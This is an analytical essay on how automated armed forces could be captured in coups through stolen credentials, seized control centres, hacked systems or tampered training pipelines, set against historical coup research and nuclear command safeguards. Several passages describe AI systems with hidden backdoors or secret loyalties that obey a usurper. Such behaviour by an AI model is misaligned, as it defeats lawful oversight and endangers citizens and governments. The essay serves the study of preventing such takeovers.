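# Stolen command credentials, coups and succession crises in automated forces

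## Why control of the keys could matter more than the loyalty of troops

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power, usually by soldiers or by people who can command them. An automated force consists of armed machines that carry out orders with few or no human soldiers between the commander and the act. No state has a fully automated army, though Ukraine and Russia already fight with ground robots and the United States is pushing its forces to adopt AI faster. There is a small body of research on who could take over such a force, and how. Much of it focuses on the command credential, which is anything a system accepts as proof that an order comes from an authorised person, such as a code, a cryptographic key or a login. A machine that checks only the credential will obey anyone who presents it, including a usurper whom soldiers could refuse to obey. Since nobody has yet staged a coup with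 an automated army, the evidence comes from related fields, mainly nuclear command, power grids, commercial software and current AI models, and applies imperfectly.

### One order, two chains of command

Suppose that a president who has lost an election orders the army to occupy the parliament building before the new members can sit.

In an army of soldiers, an order to support a coup goes to the defence minister, who can resign or ask for it in writing. The chief of staff can send it to the lawyers, which takes hours. A brigade commander can report that half the vehicles are under repair. A battalion commander can telephone a friend in another brigade to find out whether anyone else is moving, and this call may matter most, because coups depend heavily on what each unit expects the others to do. Drivers then have to move the vehicles, and at the gates a lieutenant has to tell thirty people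 to push through a crowd, which any of them can refuse to do. Most of these people will never openly refuse, but they can delay, and every hour of delay lets more people hear of the plan.

If the same president has an automated force, an aide writes the order down. An operator then enters it at a control centre (the site or software from which operators direct many machines) as a task with a place, a time and rules for opening fire. The software attaches the operator's credential and transmits the order, and each machine checks the credential and sets off. The aide or the operator could refuse, and a technician who learned of the order in time could cut the link. The order needs no one else's cooperation. A machine may report a flat battery or a blocked road, but such reports concern only whether it can carry out the order.

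Authentication establishes who sent an order, but not whether the order is lawful. In a human chain of command, every soldier can check both, however badly. In an automated force, nobody after the operator considers whether the order is lawful, and a president can replace one reluctant operator far more easily than a reluctant battalion.

### How a machine recognises authority

The simplest credential is a shared secret, such as a password or a code. A login system compares a typed password with its own record, while a code requires the sender and receiver to hold the same string of characters and check that they match. Either method proves only that the sender knows the secret. Anyone who overhears it can use it, and an enemy who captures a machine that stores the code may extract it.

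Digital signatures prevent anyone who captures a robot from using its stored key to forge orders. The commander keeps a private key, which is a very large secret number, and the machines store a public key that is mathematically linked to it. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. To sign an order *m*, the commander's software computes a signature, *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). The machine then computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which comes out true only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that text. Changing even one digit of a map reference makes the check fail. Designers normally include a serial number or a time in the signed text as well, so that an eavesdropper cannot record an order and resend it later.

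An army has too many officers, and replaces them too often, for each machine to store every officer's key. The usual solution is a root authority, which is the person, office or key that can issue and revoke all other credentials. The root key signs a statement that a certain public key belongs to the commander of a certain brigade until a certain date. The brigade commander's key signs a similar statement for an operator. A machine needs to store only the root's public key, and it checks an order by following the chain of signatures back to that key. Anyone who holds the root's private key can therefore issue a general's credentials to a person of their choice in seconds.

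Revocation withdraws a credential so that the force stops accepting it. Whoever holds the root key signs a notice naming the revoked credential, and the notice has to reach the machines. A robot out of radio contact will go on accepting a stolen key. Designers can make every credential expire after a day, but then a robot out of contact soon stops obeying its rightful commanders too. A usurper who obtains the root key can also use revocation to lock out the lawful government.

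Even a valid signature proves only that somebody used the key. The owner may have lost it, signed at gunpoint, or been dismissed an hour earlier.

### The thesis and its premises

Put together, the argument that keys could matter more than loyalty runs as follows.

1. Machines do enough of the work of force that whoever commands them can hold a capital without many soldiers.
2. The machines carry out any order that passes authentication, lawful or not.
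3. A few people or systems control authentication.
4. So whoever captures those people or systems, or already is one of those people, commands the force, whatever the troops and the public think.

"Enough" in the opening premise may mean few soldiers. Coups have succeeded with as few as ten because the rest of the army stayed in barracks. Whether machines obey every authenticated order and how many people control authentication are both design choices. Proposals exist for dividing that control, but their value depends on armies adopting them before a crisis. Another, unstated assumption in the argument is that captured control lasts. Robots need charging, rearming and repair, and the people who do that work can stop. If the machines then run down in two days, the usurper has to win within that time.

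*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines the upheavals that very rapid AI progress could bring. Even dictators, they point out, now depend on a coalition of supporters who can desert them, and a loyal army and police force of drones and robots would end that dependence. The same machines would also make coups more likely. Someone could use political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions planted by insiders or a cyberattack to take over the AI systems that control an army. That person could be a foreign enemy, an employee of the company that builds the systems, or a sitting leader who wants more power than the law allows (a self-coup).

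A footnote in the paper adds that cyberattack differs from other kinds of warfare because it can give the victim's military power to the attacker as well as disable it. This slightly overstates the historical difference, since armies have always captured guns and recruited defectors. But an attacker who holds valid command of an automated brigade doesn't have to find crews for captured weapons or persuade soldiers to defect. Taking over a system is generally harder than disabling it, so a transfer of power is possible but not necessarily the likely result of an attack.

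### Four routes to a coup with military AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest version of the case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years, and they describe four ways to use it.

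In the route called a flawed command structure, the army itself buys machines with a singular loyalty, meaning that they openly obey one person or a small group above law or institution. This could happen without a break-in or a plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to want obedient machines. A looming war might shorten testing, and engineers might train the system to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which prevails when they conflict. Human operators are responsible for the legality of what today's military systems do, while the systems just follow instructions. If future systems work the same way without operators, no one will be responsible. Training machines to follow the law may not be enough either, because people may trust them only to apply its letter, and a leader with good AI advisers could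 search for a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Machines with one would pass their tests and wait for an order from someone outside the chain of command.

The hacking route requires an attacker with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else, who disables some machines and uses the others. Armies run many different systems, which should make this hard, but Forethought argues that one company's AI may end up designing most of them in a hurry and with the same components, so a few flaws would give an attacker access to the majority.

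Finally, someone could secretly build a new force in automated factories, with no workers to raise the alarm. This is the only route that doesn't require the state's army to be automated already. The builder wouldn't need to capture any keys, but this route depends the most on future technology, since the builder must hide an industrial base as well as a plan.

The four routes come from reasoning and invented scenarios, and the evidence for them is mostly indirect. The report accepts that in 2025 military systems were neither autonomous enough nor common enough for hacking to produce a coup. But it also identifies a risk that doesn't depend on stolen keys. Under a flawed command structure, a president who holds the key by right can issue orders with genuine signatures, and better cryptography gives no protection against that. The report also observes that plotters with too little control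 to send machines into the streets may still have enough to keep them parked while a few human soldiers carry out the coup.

### An earlier argument against machines that always obey

Obedience had looked like an advantage of autonomous weapons. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed fitting them with an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned use of force against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Because machines do not suffer battle fatigue or decide to act outside the chain of command, Arkin expected them to commit fewer war crimes than people do.

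*Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) argues that the risk of hacking outweighs the ethical gain from autonomous weapons. To apply the laws of war, a machine must work out which consequences of an act matter and ignore the endless ones that do not, which philosophers call the frame problem. In Daniel Dennett's example, a robot sent to fetch a battery from a room with a bomb in it pulls out the wagon carrying both. Engineers rebuild the robot to deduce side effects, but it is still working through irrelevant ones, such as whether the walls will change colour, when the bomb goes off. Software that can handle this problem on a battlefield will be enormously complex. Complex programs contain more bugs, some of which let attackers in, so the machine best able to behave ethically is also the easiest to hijack. Klincewicz finds the same conflict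 in the US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for systems robust enough to avoid unintended engagements and also for protection against tampering, because meeting the first demand makes the second harder to meet.

Klincewicz concedes that cutting the machine's radio link would make hijacking difficult or impossible, because an attacker needs some way in. But the machine would then resemble an artillery shell that picks its own targets, and would suit few settings other than a desert or the open sea.

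Klincewicz admits in a note that the argument assumes hacked weapons would do more harm than soldiers who break the rules. The supporting cases are also weak. Militants in Iraq recorded video from American Predator drones, but that is far short of steering them. And the code that verifies a signature can stay small even if the code that tells a bus from a tank is vast, though a bug in the larger program may still let an attacker bypass the signature check. Lennart Maschmeyer's *Subverting Skynet* (2022) reaches a more cautious version of the same conclusion, that adversaries can exploit flaws in autonomous weapons to degrade them, disable them or even turn them on their makers.

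Klincewicz counts reliable obedience as the benefit of automated forces and hijacking as the drawback. But obedience is itself the danger in a coup by insiders, because they don't need to hijack the system.

### What a usurper could capture

Three targets recur in these arguments. They differ in what they give a usurper and in how the defenders could get it back.

Someone who steals a credential can issue orders in its owner's name until the owner notices and the revocation reaches the machines. If the thief has the root key, however, the thief decides which credentials count as revoked.

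Whoever seizes a control centre, physically or through its software, can use the accounts of everyone on shift and alter what those people see. Withdrawing one officer's key therefore does little good. The defenders have to retake the centre or switch the machines to taking orders from a different one.

The training pipeline is the data, code, computers and people that produce an AI model and its later versions. Someone who controls it can change how machines respond to orders, so that the force serves someone else even while its legitimate commanders hold every key. They have to wait for the army to install the new model before the change takes effect, but it then persists after passwords are changed, and possibly after a new government takes office.

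### How automated armed forces are in 2026

The best figures come from Ukraine and mostly concern supply runs. *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) cites counts from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's combat data system, showing that ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. *Україна щодня застосовує понад 1000 роботів* (Ганжа, for the news agency UNIAN, 2026) cites Defence Ministry data showing that the monthly total had reached 31,398 by October. Most of the robots still carry cargo, the wounded and the dead, and take no direct part in combat.

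Some ground robots do fight. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps reportedly sent 28 armed ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists two with automatic grenade launchers, eighteen with anti-tank weapons and eight built to drive up and explode. Those numbers come from Russian Telegram channels, which also reported that the attack failed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones won the engagement and adds that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Russia uses them too, though nobody seems sure how many it has. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports both that claim and the Ukrainian General Staff's count of 3,213 since 2022.

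*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the front line as "increasingly held by machines", but people control those machines. Defense Express, for example, describes the gun-carrying robots at Lyman as remotely operated. The enemy can jam their radio link, which gives armies a strong reason to let the machines do more by themselves. An assault on a trench is also a poor guide to a coup, in which a force has to find ministers, hold buildings and face crowds of its own citizens. The Ukrainian record supports the claim that armies can put large robot fleets into service within a year, but it does not yet show that such machines could hold a capital.

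In June 2026 President Trump directed the US military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). By September critics at a Washington hearing were warning that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that there is no agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means.

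According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June 2026 would require autonomous systems to allow human supervision, record how they selected targets, and include ways for people to intervene, shut the system down or take manual control. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and create a single command for robotics and autonomous systems. These rules are designed for machines that malfunction, and they offer less protection against a commander who deliberately misuses machines that work. A shutdown signal is itself an order that the machine has to authenticate. If many people hold the credentials to send it, an enemy has more chances to steal them, but if only a few do, a usurper can more easily identify and arrest them.

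## How coups succeed or fail among human soldiers

A coup can succeed with a very small part of an army. In December 1967 sixty paratroopers overthrew the ruler of Dahomey (now Benin), and in February 1966 five hundred soldiers from an army of ten thousand removed President Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana. First (1970) gives both figures in *The Barrel of a Gun* and reduces the method to a short list that starts with "Get the keys of the armoury" and continues with the barracks, the radio station, the post office, the airport and the president.

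The keys to an armoury don't explain why the other 9,500 Ghanaian soldiers didn't stop the plotters. Some officers had their own reasons to want Nkrumah gone. *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (De Bruin 2020) describes how they took his plans for a new militia, separate from the army, as a sign that he meant to replace them. But most soldiers in most coups have no such grievance, and they still stay in barracks.

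A small force can lose power just as quickly if somebody decides to fight it. On 17 February 1964, an army lieutenant and a police lieutenant in Gabon led rebels who arrested President Léon Mba and forced him to announce his resignation on the radio. According to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), French troops began flying in the next day, took the rebels' main camp after a five-hour attack on the 19th, and returned Mba to office on the 20th. The French soldiers took orders from Paris and, unlike Gabonese officers, did not have to guess which side the rest of the Gabonese army would choose. Much of the research on coups is about how officers decide when they do have to guess.

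### Battles, elections and coordination

One school treats a coup as a small battle that the more competent side will win. Its best-known work, Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, stresses secrecy, speed and tactical skill. Another school treats a coup as a violent election, in which each side tries to persuade undecided officers and politicians that its cause is right.

Singh (2014), in *Seizing power*, rejects both. The book draws on a database of every known coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews, mostly about Ghana. Of the 471 attempts in the database, 238 succeeded, just over half. According to the political science site Good Authority, the book examines seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

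The battle account has trouble explaining why so few people die. Both sides in a coup belong to the same army and want to govern the country afterwards, so they avoid heavy fighting, and the side that seems to be losing usually surrenders or runs. Ghanaian officers told Singh that they would not sacrifice their men for a lost cause. The interviews count against the election account too. As Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarises them, most of the officers said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, and that meant joining whoever was going to win. (Officers looking back on a coup may prefer to remember prudence than ambition, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds.)

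Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Officers may join plotters they all dislike if each expects the others to join. This is why plotters want the radio station. Their broadcast should say little about the justice of the cause and announce that the coup has already won and the army supports it. Sutton (2016), in *Seizing Power*, highlights Singh's phrase for this, "making a fact". Hugo Chávez's coup attempt in Venezuela had wide support, but according to Singh it failed because the plotters garbled their message.

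### When an officer joins

The choice can be written as a simple rule. Suppose that an officer who backs a winning coup gains *b*, that one who backs a losing coup suffers *c*, and that staying out brings nothing either way. If the officer believes that the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is better than nothing when

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

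Suppose a promotion is worth *b* = 1 to the officer, and prison or a firing squad is a loss of *c* = 3. The threshold is then 3/4, so the officer joins only if the coup looks more than 75% likely to succeed. The officer's opinion of the plotters matters only through its effect on *b*.

Suppose an officer thinks the coup has a 60% chance of succeeding and therefore stays in barracks. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that plotters who are going to win broadcast on the radio nine times in ten, and those who are going to lose do so three times in ten. Hearing the plotters on air should then triple the officer's odds from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%, and the officer joins. If the expected hour passes with only the usual programmes, the officer's estimate should fall to about 18%.

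A public broadcast reaches everyone at once. Each officer knows that the others have heard it, expects some of them to change sides, and so thinks the coup is more likely to succeed. A false claim of victory can become true this way. Private telephone calls to each garrison could deliver the same message, but the officers who received them could not be sure what anyone else had heard.

Under this rule alone, the officers could all join or all stay out, depending on what they expect the others to do. To predict which will happen, game theorists use a "global game", in which each officer has slightly different information about how strong the government is. Suppose the coup needs a share *θ* of the officers to succeed. An officer who is exactly undecided doesn't know whether colleagues are more or less hopeful, so any share of joiners, from none to all, seems equally likely. The chance that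 at least *θ* will join is then 1 − *θ*. Setting this equal to the 75% threshold gives *θ* = 25%, so with these payoffs a coup succeeds only if it needs no more than a quarter of the officers.

It is uncertain how well this model describes real plotters. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), which estimates such a model, notes that theorists of coordination and researchers who count coups have mostly worked separately. It also cites Heinemann (2024), who found only limited support for the way global games select an outcome.

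Staying out is rarely as safe as the simple rule implies. If victorious plotters impose a penalty of *d* on officers who didn't join, the threshold for joining falls to *c* / (*b* + *c* + *d*). If *d* is 2, the cautious officer in the example needs a 50% chance of success to join, instead of 75%.

### Rank, and what plotters have to lose

Coups led by generals succeed more often than coups led by captains. Singh attributes this to the influence generals have without using force. They know the other commanders and control much of the information that reaches the army, and people tend to believe them when they say the outcome is settled.

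*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) gives the clearest figures. It covers 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and divides them by the plotters' position in politics as well as in the army. Elite officers, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts. All others, whom the study calls combat officers, succeeded in 29%. Officers of the same rank could fall into either group. Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt was a colonel in both 1952 and 1954, but the study classes the first coup as a combat officers' coup and the second as an elite coup because he had joined the junta by then.

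These rates fit the coordination account, but they fit the battle account almost as well because, as Sutton points out, high-ranking officers may simply have more soldiers and weapons.

Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, raises another problem with drawing conclusions from success rates. Plotters choose when to act, and they do so as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging. The success rate therefore measures how much risk plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. Capozza uses this to explain why the rate stays near one-half even as coups become rarer.

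This reading looks plausible when the joining rule is applied to the success rates by rank. Plotters who strike at a 29% chance must value winning about 2.4 times as much as they fear losing. Those who wait for a 76% chance must fear losing more than three times as much as they value winning. An army chief who already has a seat in government has a good deal to lose, while a captain with few prospects may not. The gap between 76% and 29% could therefore come partly from generals waiting for better odds, so it does not reliably measure the advantage that their rank confers.

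In Capozza's model, a person's weight in a coup comes from arms, command and proximity, and people who have none of these add nothing, however many there are. Sixty paratroopers beside the president's house can therefore outweigh a division in a distant province. In an automated force, a valid credential would supply both arms and command, even to someone with no standing among officers. The plotters would still need proximity, at least if they had to arrest the president.

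Fear appears in the model much as *d* does in the rule above. Because the winners purge the losers, officers who would rather wait have a reason to commit early, and a reputation for savagery helps a plotter recruit. But if the future junta looks likely to purge its own members, *b* falls too, and joining is no longer attractive.

### Objections from Japan and Turkey

Orbach, a historian of military revolts in Germany and Japan, accepts the coordination theory in general but thinks Singh took it too far. Singh's data start in 1950, which leaves out earlier European, Chinese and Japanese coups, and seven of his eight close case studies are from Ghana. The eighth is the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders had more force than Boris Yeltsin but lost their nerve. Orbach mainly objects that this selection made it too easy to dismiss the role of ideology and civilians.

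In Japan on 26 February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of the district. For some hours, events fit the coordination theory well. The army's senior leadership was divided, the generals who sympathised with the rebels were better placed than their opponents, and undecided officers began to think the rebels might win. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if the generals would not act. The rebels regarded the emperor's authority as divine and had claimed only to be removing traitorous advisers. Their senior allies deserted them, then their soldiers did too, and the revolt collapsed without a battle.

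The coordination theory could explain the emperor's order as a kind of broadcast, from which every officer learned what all the others would now do. But the order had that effect because of what the officers already believed about emperors, and the same words from the prime minister would have achieved much less. A theory that leaves out ideology can describe how officers converge on a winner, but it can't predict which leader they will follow.

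The coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016 is harder for Singh to explain, because the plotters did what he says successful plotters do. Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that soldiers took over the state broadcaster TRT, the channel CNN Türk and the newspaper *Hürriyet*. But they had failed to kill or capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who spoke to the country through an iPhone. All the main opposition parties denounced the coup, and crowds surrounded the tanks.

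When a government can shut plotters out, hearing them on air is strong evidence that they are winning. The evidence is weaker in a country with dozens of channels and widespread phone ownership, where even a doomed plot can reach the public. In the radio example, if losing plotters get on air eight times in ten and winning ones nine times in ten, the broadcast raises the officer's confidence from 60% to only about 63%, well short of the 75% needed. In Benin in December 2025, plotters appeared on national television but failed to seize the president. They then took senior generals hostage, apparently to force a negotiation, according to the Journal of Democracy.

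The Turkish crowds may not contradict Capozza's claim that numbers count for nothing, though they seem to. Blocking a column of tanks is much easier than taking over a state, but only if the crews are reluctant to fire.

Erica De Bruin's work on rival security forces gives another reason to think that coup outcomes depend on more than expectations. Rulers often set up militias, armed police or presidential guards to balance the army. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) combines data from many countries with sixteen case studies and finds that these forces make coups more likely to fail, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist rather than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. In terms of the joining rule, a guardsman whose unit the new rulers would disband has a negative *b*, so no broadcast will make joining worthwhile for him. However, the presence of such a force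 also makes a coup more likely to escalate into civil war, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

### The plot of 20 July 1944

The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in 1944 set out to take control of an army through its own command channel, using a genuine emergency plan called Valkyrie. Jander (2019), in *Coup by Teleprinter*, traces the plan to the winter of 1941–42, when the General Army Office in Berlin prepared it to raise reinforcements quickly. General Friedrich Olbricht, who headed the office and opposed the regime, extended the plan to cover unrest at home, such as a revolt by prisoners of war. This gave the army an acceptable reason to send troops into German cities.

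In 1943 Henning von Tresckow added rapid-reaction units to the Valkyrie plan, and Claus von Stauffenberg then turned it into the outline of a coup. The commanders of Germany's seventeen military districts already had the official version. Every Friday they reported the strength and readiness of their Valkyrie units to Olbricht's staff, so the conspirators received a weekly account of the troops they meant to use, mostly from officers who knew nothing of the plot.

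The conspirators against Hitler planned to send a teleprinter order telling units to be ready within six hours, then further messages giving them their objectives. Stauffenberg's *Telex Message by the Conspiratorial Stauffenberg Group* (1944) opens by announcing Hitler's death. It accuses party leaders of trying to seize power behind the army's back and says the government has declared martial law and given command of the armed forces to the signatory, Field Marshal Erwin von Witzleben. Army commanders would take charge of the police, the Nazi party, public transport and the Waffen-SS. The next message ordered troops to occupy telephone exchanges and transmitters and to arrest party and SS leaders. Four more messages contained martial-law decrees. Soldiers who obeyed would have believed they were defending the state against a coup.

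The weak point was Colonel General Friedrich Fromm, who commanded the Reserve Army, the forces stationed inside Germany. Only Hitler and Fromm had the authority to put Valkyrie into effect, and Fromm had never committed to the plot. Stauffenberg had become Fromm's chief of staff on 1 July, which let him work closely with the officer whose signature the conspirators needed and gave him access to Hitler's briefings.

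Stauffenberg's bomb exploded at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia at 12.42 pm. It killed four people, but not Hitler. General Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief signals officer, was supposed to isolate the headquarters. He blocked most calls for a time, but the site had several communications networks that no single officer could shut down, and by late afternoon Hitler's staff were sending orders again.

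In Berlin the conspirators lost more than three hours waiting for reliable news. At about 4 pm Olbricht and Colonel Albrecht Mertz von Quirnheim launched Valkyrie. Olbricht asked Fromm to approve the orders, but Fromm telephoned the headquarters, learned from Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel that Hitler was alive, and refused. The conspirators locked him up and sent out orders in his name anyway.

During the attempted coup against Hitler on July 20, 1944, some army units followed the conspirators' orders for a few hours. Troops began to march on the government quarter in Berlin, commanders in Vienna, Prague and Kassel carried out some of the orders, and the army in Paris disarmed the SS and the Gestapo. But most districts received the orders late, along with contrary ones from Hitler's headquarters, according to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *The Attempted Coup of July 20, 1944*. The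 conspirators never gained control of a radio station, and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived.

The best troops available in the capital were a guard battalion under Major Otto Ernst Remer, who obeyed the plotters' order to seal off the ministries. One of Remer's officers grew suspicious and went to Goebbels, who still had a working telephone. Goebbels sent for Remer and at about 7 pm put him through to Hitler, who asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Remer did. Hitler promoted him to colonel and gave him full powers to suppress the revolt, and Remer turned the battalion against the plotters.

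Until 9.05 pm, Stauffenberg kept telling the districts that Hitler was dead. Shortly before midnight Fromm, free again and anxious to look loyal, had Stauffenberg, Olbricht and two others shot. The regime executed almost 200 people for the plot, and executed Fromm in March 1945.

Jander thinks the conspirators relied too heavily on the formula "Orders = Obedience". Orbach finds some support for the coordination theory here, since many officers went along with the coup while they believed the whole army had joined, and deserted when they heard on the radio that it had not. But everyone involved also assumed that German soldiers would not follow a coup while Hitler lived. The soldiers had sworn a personal oath to him, and many admired him. Once they knew he was alive, they no longer believed assurances that the rest of the army had joined.

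### The same orders sent to machines

If the seventeen districts had held machines that checked only credentials, the result would have depended on whose credential the designers required.

Automated forces would have moved at four o'clock if they had been set up to accept a Valkyrie order from the General Army Office. The order came from that office, over the right network, and invoked a plan that every recipient already held. No district commander would have telephoned East Prussia to ask whether Hitler was really dead, and no suspicious subordinate would have gone to Goebbels. The human forces had six hours to get ready, but automated ones might have needed only minutes. The conspirators would then have had a good chance of taking the radio stations before anyone used them to announce that Hitler had survived.

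If the machines had required Fromm's own key, his refusal would have stopped the coup, as long as only he could use it. But busy commanders let their chiefs of staff sign routine papers, and if Fromm had lent Stauffenberg the key for such work, his refusal would have come too late. Even if he had not lent it, the conspirators could have taken the key when they took him prisoner.

Witzleben's telex would have fared worse with machines than it did with people. He had been on the reserve list, and the conspirators relied on the field marshal's old reputation to make the troops accept his appointment. A machine would check for a chain of signatures leading back to the root authority and, finding none, would reject the message. It would do so even if Hitler had died and a real government had appointed Witzleben, unless somebody with the root key had certified him as the new commander.

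Hitler's counter-orders would also have been more effective with machines, if they got through. Officers who received both sets of messages hesitated, compared notes and waited for more news. Machines built to obey the higher credential would have switched sides as soon as Hitler's headquarters reached them, regardless of who seemed to be winning. The conspirators would therefore have had to cut the headquarters' links completely, because a machine out of contact carries on with its last valid order. Fellgiebel's partial cut would have left some machines on each side.

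Soldiers' judgement, which accounts of automated coups usually treat as a safeguard, can also protect a dictator. On 20 July 1944 that judgement, mixed with loyalty and fear, led many officers to refuse or abandon the plotters' Valkyrie orders, which kept Hitler in power for nine more months. Machines that obeyed those orders might have ended the regime that summer, but they would also have obeyed them against an elected government.

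Major Remer's telephone call was a crude form of authentication because it relied on his memory of how Hitler sounded. Software can now imitate a voice well enough to deceive people who know the speaker, so an officer in Remer's position today would need better proof.

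## Codes and keys that authorise force

Nuclear forces have long faced a harder version of Major Remer's problem. An underground missile crew has minutes to decide whether an order really comes from the president, and cannot check by asking to hear a familiar voice. States developed codes to authenticate such orders decades ago, and most of these codes have a counterpart in an automated army.

In 1945 the United States had no such system of codes and keys. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to General Carl Spaatz to drop atomic bombs on Japan. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, finds that President Truman had little part in issuing it. Truman took control of any further use that August, and in 1948 the National Security Council adopted a policy that left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Today only the president can order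 a US nuclear attack.

### From the president's card to the launch crew

The US president carries a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with codes unique to the holder of the office. A military aide stays close by with the "football", a briefcase containing communications equipment and a book of prepared attack plans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president may confer with advisers, then picks a plan and uses the card to prove his identity to officers at the Pentagon. Gronlund (2018) adds that the code on the card changes periodically. The codes only identify the president and cannot launch weapons, although people often call them launch codes.

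Officers in the Pentagon's war room then turn the decision into a short coded message in a fixed format. It includes the plan, the time, authentication codes and any codes the crews need to unlock their weapons. Crews in missile bunkers and submarines compare the message with sealed codes they already hold, and disregard it if the two do not match. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, estimated that the war room would execute the order about a minute after receiving it. Land-based missiles would fire two minutes later and submarines within fifteen, and nobody could call the missiles back.

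Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. The defence secretary might help to confirm that the president gave it, but an officer in the war room can do that instead. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication", not the chain of command. Officers must still refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

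Crews further down the chain of command have even less information for judging an order. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, asked how a crew could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The crew could check the order's origin, but not the president's sanity. The Air Force took Hering off the course and later discharged him.

Presidents have also misplaced the card. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost it for months. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in a pocket, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. A cleaner who found it first could hardly have started a war, because they would have had to know what it was, reach the war room on a line its officers trusted, and pass for a president who was publicly known to be in hospital. The loss was a bigger problem for Reagan himself,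 who no longer had his usual means of proving who he was.

### Locks and pairs of people

Crews use authentication codes to determine whether they should fire. A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating until someone enters the right code. The idea owes much to conditions in Europe around 1960, when allied aircraft were loaded with American bombs and the main obstacle to their misuse was an American sentry with a rifle. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons assigned to NATO. The first were mechanical combination locks. Later ones are electronic and sit so deep inside the weapon that bypassing them would mean rebuilding much of it. Entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon.

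These locks make it possible to hold a weapon without being able to use it. An allied government that seized an American base would get the bombs but not the codes, which higher headquarters keep until they release the weapons for use. Ukraine was in a similar position with the Soviet warheads it inherited in 1991.

The two-person rule covers the people who handle weapons and codes. Nobody may be alone with either, and each member of a pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the bunkers that control Minuteman missiles, two officers have separate locks on the safe that holds the authentication codes, and they turn their launch keys at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second bunker must also send the launch command, so two conspiring officers cannot launch the missiles by themselves. These checks amount to a simple quorum (the minimum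 number of credential holders who must approve an order), but the president can order a launch without anyone's agreement.

Armed services have sometimes resisted locks on their weapons. For decades American missile submarines could launch without a code from outside, because the Navy feared that a submerged boat might never receive one. In the 1990s the Navy began keeping a launch key in a safe that the crew can open only with a combination sent with the order. British missile submarines still need no code from shore. Bruce Blair wrote in 2004 that the US Strategic Air Command had for years set the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used that code.

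### The always/never dilemma

Commanders want nuclear weapons always to work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), because measures that help meet one requirement tend to undermine the other. If only the president holds the codes, a general cannot start a war, but an enemy who kills the president may prevent any reply. Giving codes to submarine captains solves that problem, but it lets dozens of people fire without permission. The Soviet Union tried to avoid the choice with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leaders had died.

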